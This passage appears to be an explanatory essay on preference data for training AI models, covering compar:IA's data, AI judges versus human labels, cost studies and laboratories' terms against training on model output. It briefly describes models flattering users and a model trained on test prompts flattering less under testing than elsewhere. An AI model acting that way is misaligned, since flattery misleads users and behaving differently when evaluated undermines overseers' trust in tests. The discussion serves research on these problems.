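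Such access may also make consent less free than two agreement screens suggest. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. These users may have had to give up their privacy to use an assistant at all.

### When large laboratories train on the same data

Termignon and colleagues thank AI laboratories that have used compar:IA's data without publicly disclosing that they did. Their use doesn't stop universities from using the same data. A small research group also has more to gain from it than a large laboratory. Suppose a university with 50,000 comparisons and a laboratory with 50 million each add 200,000 from compar:IA. If these votes were as useful as the summary comparisons that Stiennon's team collected at OpenAI, the university's reward model would become about 2.6 percentage points more accurate, and the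 laboratory's would improve by less than 0.01 points.

Open data can become unreliable for testing a model that has been trained on it. If a safety group uses published compar:IA prompts to check whether a new model flatters people, and the developer has trained on those prompts, the model may flatter them less in the test than it does elsewhere. The main WildChat release leaves out 14,743 conversations, which were kept for a separate benchmark. compar:IA could also hold back each month's newest conversations until independent groups had used them for testing, but universities without early access would have to wait too.

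Secret use also makes the licence harder to enforce. A university that trained on restricted answers from proprietary models would have to describe this in its paper, and the models' owners could object, but a laboratory that did the same and published nothing would probably go unnoticed.

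## How far AI feedback can replace human labels

Human feedback data would matter less if a model could judge answers as well as people do. A model can already compare two answers for about a cent, while a person's comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In recent experiments, researchers trained small assistants mostly on a few hundred dollars' worth of AI-made data. Researchers still need human labels to find out where a model judges badly, though they may need thousands rather than millions. Leading laboratories also restrict what anyone may train on their models' output.

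### How a model labels answers

The developer first writes a guide to what makes an answer good, which might include the rule "Prefer the answer that corrects a mistaken belief, even if it is less agreeable." Suppose a user writes that she feels fine and has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets. One answer congratulates her, and the other explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. A second model, the judge, receives the guide, her message and both answers, and outputs "A" or "B". Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so developers often shuffle the order and run the judge several times. The developer uses the majority choice as the label and trains a reward model on these labels, as it would on human votes.

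The judge's confidence can also help train the reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to calculate it from the probabilities the judge gives to each possible reply. If "A" has a probability of 0.72 and "B" 0.08, with the rest spread over other words, dividing 0.72 by their total of 0.80 gives A a 90% chance of being the better answer. Developers can then train the reward model on this figure, which reflects how strongly the judge preferred A. Some developers skip the reward model and have the judge score answers during training.

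Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, named after its list of written principles. It replaced only the human labels for harmlessness. An AI judge decided which answers were less harmful, but people still decided which were more helpful, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

Some rewards need no preference judgement because a program can check the answer. It can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run a set of tests on its code. Lambert treats training on these rewards as a separate stage from preference training, which he says is largely about style and other qualities that are hard to measure. A program could check whether an answer about the tablets mentions a doctor, but not whether it would persuade the user to see one. Checkable rewards have therefore reduced the need for human labels in mathematics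 and code, but they are not evidence that a model can replace people's judgement elsewhere.

### What the same money buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI-made preference data at equal cost. They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. They priced a human comparison at $1.30, an estimate based on an earlier annotation project. An AI-made comparison cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries, nearly all of it for an AI judge that voted 32 times on each pair. For helpfulness, $100 therefore bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 AI-made ones. They scored the trained models by how often another AI judge preferred their answers to reference answers.

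With AI-made data, the models made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off or got worse. Olmo 3's helpfulness win rate, for example, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Human data improved the models little at these budgets. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, the best human dataset overtook the AI-made data on helpfulness for two of the three models.

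On summaries, human data never matched AI-made data. Llama 3.1 won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data, but its best result with AI-made data was 72%. Qwen 2.5's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after $300 of human comparisons, and took about $7,800 to recover. Price alone doesn't explain the gap, because the largest human sets had about as many pairs as the 10,000 to 20,000 AI-made pairs that a few hundred dollars bought.

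The experiment compares whole datasets rather than labels alone, because a model also wrote the conversations and answers in the AI-made data. The AI judge that scored the results may also have been biased towards the style of AI-written text. Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling 50 comparisons for each task. On summaries, the two agreed only 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The judge agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with the other 66%. With so few comparisons, each of these figures could be off by more than ten points. The study is good evidence that AI-made data is cheap and does well on the usual tests, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the resulting summaries.

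The human datasets also produced very different results. Models improved steadily as they were trained on more of Nvidia's HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines. Training on the Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes made all three models worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that comments can win votes by being funny or visible as well as helpful, and that forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Reddit votes may therefore be worth less for training assistants than their scarcity suggests, though they are still useful for studying how people judge one another's writing.

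### Using people to correct the judge

The same team also tried mixing human and AI-made comparisons, spending 95–99% of a $13,000 budget on the human ones and the rest on the AI ones. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, got better results by choosing which pairs people saw. A judge labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs. If the judge's chosen answer scores much higher than the other, the label is probably right. If the gap is small or negative, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data and may well be wrong. People label a selection of these doubtful pairs, and the program reverses the labels where the conflict is strongest without asking anyone. The team then retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

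On a set of assistant conversations and a set of Reddit summaries, people had to label only 6–7% of the pairs for the full set of labels to be about as accurate as full human annotation. Models trained on these labels did better than models trained on all the human ones. The team could measure this only because people had already labelled both datasets in full.

The two studies are compatible, because Banerjee and colleagues pooled separate datasets, whereas Xu and colleagues had people correct the judge's mistakes on the same pairs. Lester James Miranda and colleagues instead trained a program to predict which combination of human and AI labels would produce the best reward model. The combination it chose beat either kind alone. Miranda's team tested the reward models directly and by using them to pick the best of several answers, but *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that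 they did not train an assistant with them.

Targeted correction could make a large difference to a university's budget. Here is what labels for 10,000 pairs would cost at the prices above and at the expert pay of about $85 an hour at Mercor:

| Who labels the pairs | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 10,000 × $0.01 | $100 |
| Crowdworkers | 10,000 × $1.30 | $13,000 |
| A model, with crowdworkers labelling 7% | $100 + 700 × $1.30 | $1,010 |
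| Experts hired directly, 15 minutes a pair | 2,500 hours × $85 | $212,500 |
| A model, with the same experts labelling 7% | $100 + 175 hours × $85 | $14,975 |

The last option would fit within one of Arena's $50,000 grants. The saving is less certain for expert work, because the method was tested on everyday conversations and summaries. An AI judge may make more mistakes about tax or medicine, and experts may need longer than 15 minutes for the pairs that were difficult for it.

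### What people are still needed for

The best argument that human data now matters less concerns its quality as well as its price. People vote inconsistently and can reward the wrong qualities. Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers even when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims. An AI judge told to prefer answers that correct such claims might serve those users better than 82 million votes would. If so, a laboratory that cannot buy a platform's votes may lose little, and a safety group could train a less flattering assistant without them.

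This argument is convincing about how much human data training requires, but much less so about whether anyone can do without human labels altogether, because someone has to check that the judge follows the guide as its writers intended.

Lambert describes human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI labels as less noisy but more biased. Noise averages out as the number of labels grows, but bias does not. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines a judge as biased when its chance of preferring an answer differs from people's. Suppose an AI judge picks the warmer answer in 70% of pairs and people would pick it in 58%. Collecting 100,000 AI labels would give a precise estimate of the judge's rate but would not show how often people prefer the warmer answer. Having people label 1,000 of those pairs, chosen at random, would give their rate to within about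 three percentage points. At $1.30 per label, this would cost $1,300, which a small research group can afford.

A second AI judge is a poor substitute for this check. Banerjee and colleagues compared their scoring judge with a newer and larger one, and the two agreed 84% of the time on helpfulness and 66% on summaries. Disagreements show researchers where something needs attention, but judges that agree may both be right or may share a bias toward long answers, which is known in AI judges. None of these experiments measured how often judges make the same error, and measuring that would require human labels.

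Some questions have no correct answer for the judge to find. A grieving man might ask a chatbot whether his wife is in heaven. The judge could consistently apply a rule that favors answers respecting his faith, or one that favors neutral answers. But somebody has to choose the rule, and people from different countries or religions may choose differently. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* recommends human feedback for values and subjective matters, but this is advice rather than an experimental result. Some evidence for it comes from Miranda and colleagues, who found that prompts with moderate safety concerns were among those that gained most from human labels.

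An AI judge can also match most people's preferences while getting a minority's wrong. If 90% of users want blunt advice and 10% want gentle advice, a judge that always picks the blunt answer will agree with users 90% of the time and be wrong for everyone in the minority. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proposes using a limited number of human labels for the comparisons that would best represent different types of user, and letting a model label the rest. To do this, researchers must know who gave each label. PRISM records this information, but compar:IA does not.

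### Who may train on a judge's labels

A university that uses AI feedback depends less on Reddit, Arena and annotation vendors, but it depends on whoever owns the model that gives the feedback. The owner can raise the price, change the model halfway through a study, retire it, or limit what customers train on its answers.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to "use outputs to train an AI model" without the company's prior authorisation. The ban covers even models that don't compete with Claude, and the clause makes no exception for research. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's commercial terms, as copied on ConductAtlas, are narrower and forbid customers to train competing models "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". A university that pays for Claude through the API has to comply with both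 documents.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from using output to develop models "that compete with OpenAI’s products and services". It has no exception for research, but it allows models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" if the customer does not distribute or sell them. A reward model might qualify, because it sorts answers into better and worse ones. ConductAtlas lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026, so a university would need to check that the exception still stands before relying on it.

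Suppose an academic group has a commercial model label 10,000 pairs of answers for flattery:

| What the group does next | OpenAI's May 2025 terms | Anthropic's current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts how often people preferred the flattering answer | Allowed | Outside the training ban |
| Trains a reward model and keeps it private | Probably allowed | Needs authorisation |
| Publishes the reward model | Allowed only if it does not compete with OpenAI | Needs authorisation |
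| Trains and releases a small assistant | Depends on what counts as competing | Needs authorisation |

OpenAI's agreement gives customers ownership of the output but still bans them from using it to compete. A research group could study the labels freely, but it might be unable to release a model trained on them, which other laboratories would need to repeat the work. Small research groups face the same problem with licensed human data.

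Laboratories impose these limits mainly because of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In a joint advisory in September 2026, US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, including Claude and GPT (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that the companies used proxies to avoid detection and broke the laboratories' terms. They also call distillation in general a "legitimate and useful technique in AI research".

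The accusations give laboratories a reason to enforce their terms more strictly, but the restrictions are older. OpenAI's terms already included both the ban on competing models and the exception for classifiers in August 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). ConductAtlas does not list the training ban among the changes in Anthropic's November policy.

Preference labels reveal much less than the outputs at issue in those accusations. A label that is only "A" or "B" carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 of them amount to about 12 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 2,000-word article. Labels can still pass on a judge's tastes, and a judge that explains each choice reveals more. Even so, a laboratory would risk little by letting universities train and publish reward models based on bare labels. Neither company's clause distinguishes bare labels from other outputs, so a group that uses Claude has to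 ask for permission.

The group could avoid these terms by using a judge whose weights anyone can download. Banerjee and colleagues did this throughout their study, partly so that nobody could change the judge during the experiment and others could repeat it. Their judge, Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B, has a licence that permits commercial use. They still plan to release their AI-made data for non-commercial research only, because they started each conversation from an invented user profile, and the licence for those profiles requires it. Alibaba has also not published the human feedback behind Qwen-3-32B, so a university that trains on the model's labels cannot find out whose preferences it is passing on.
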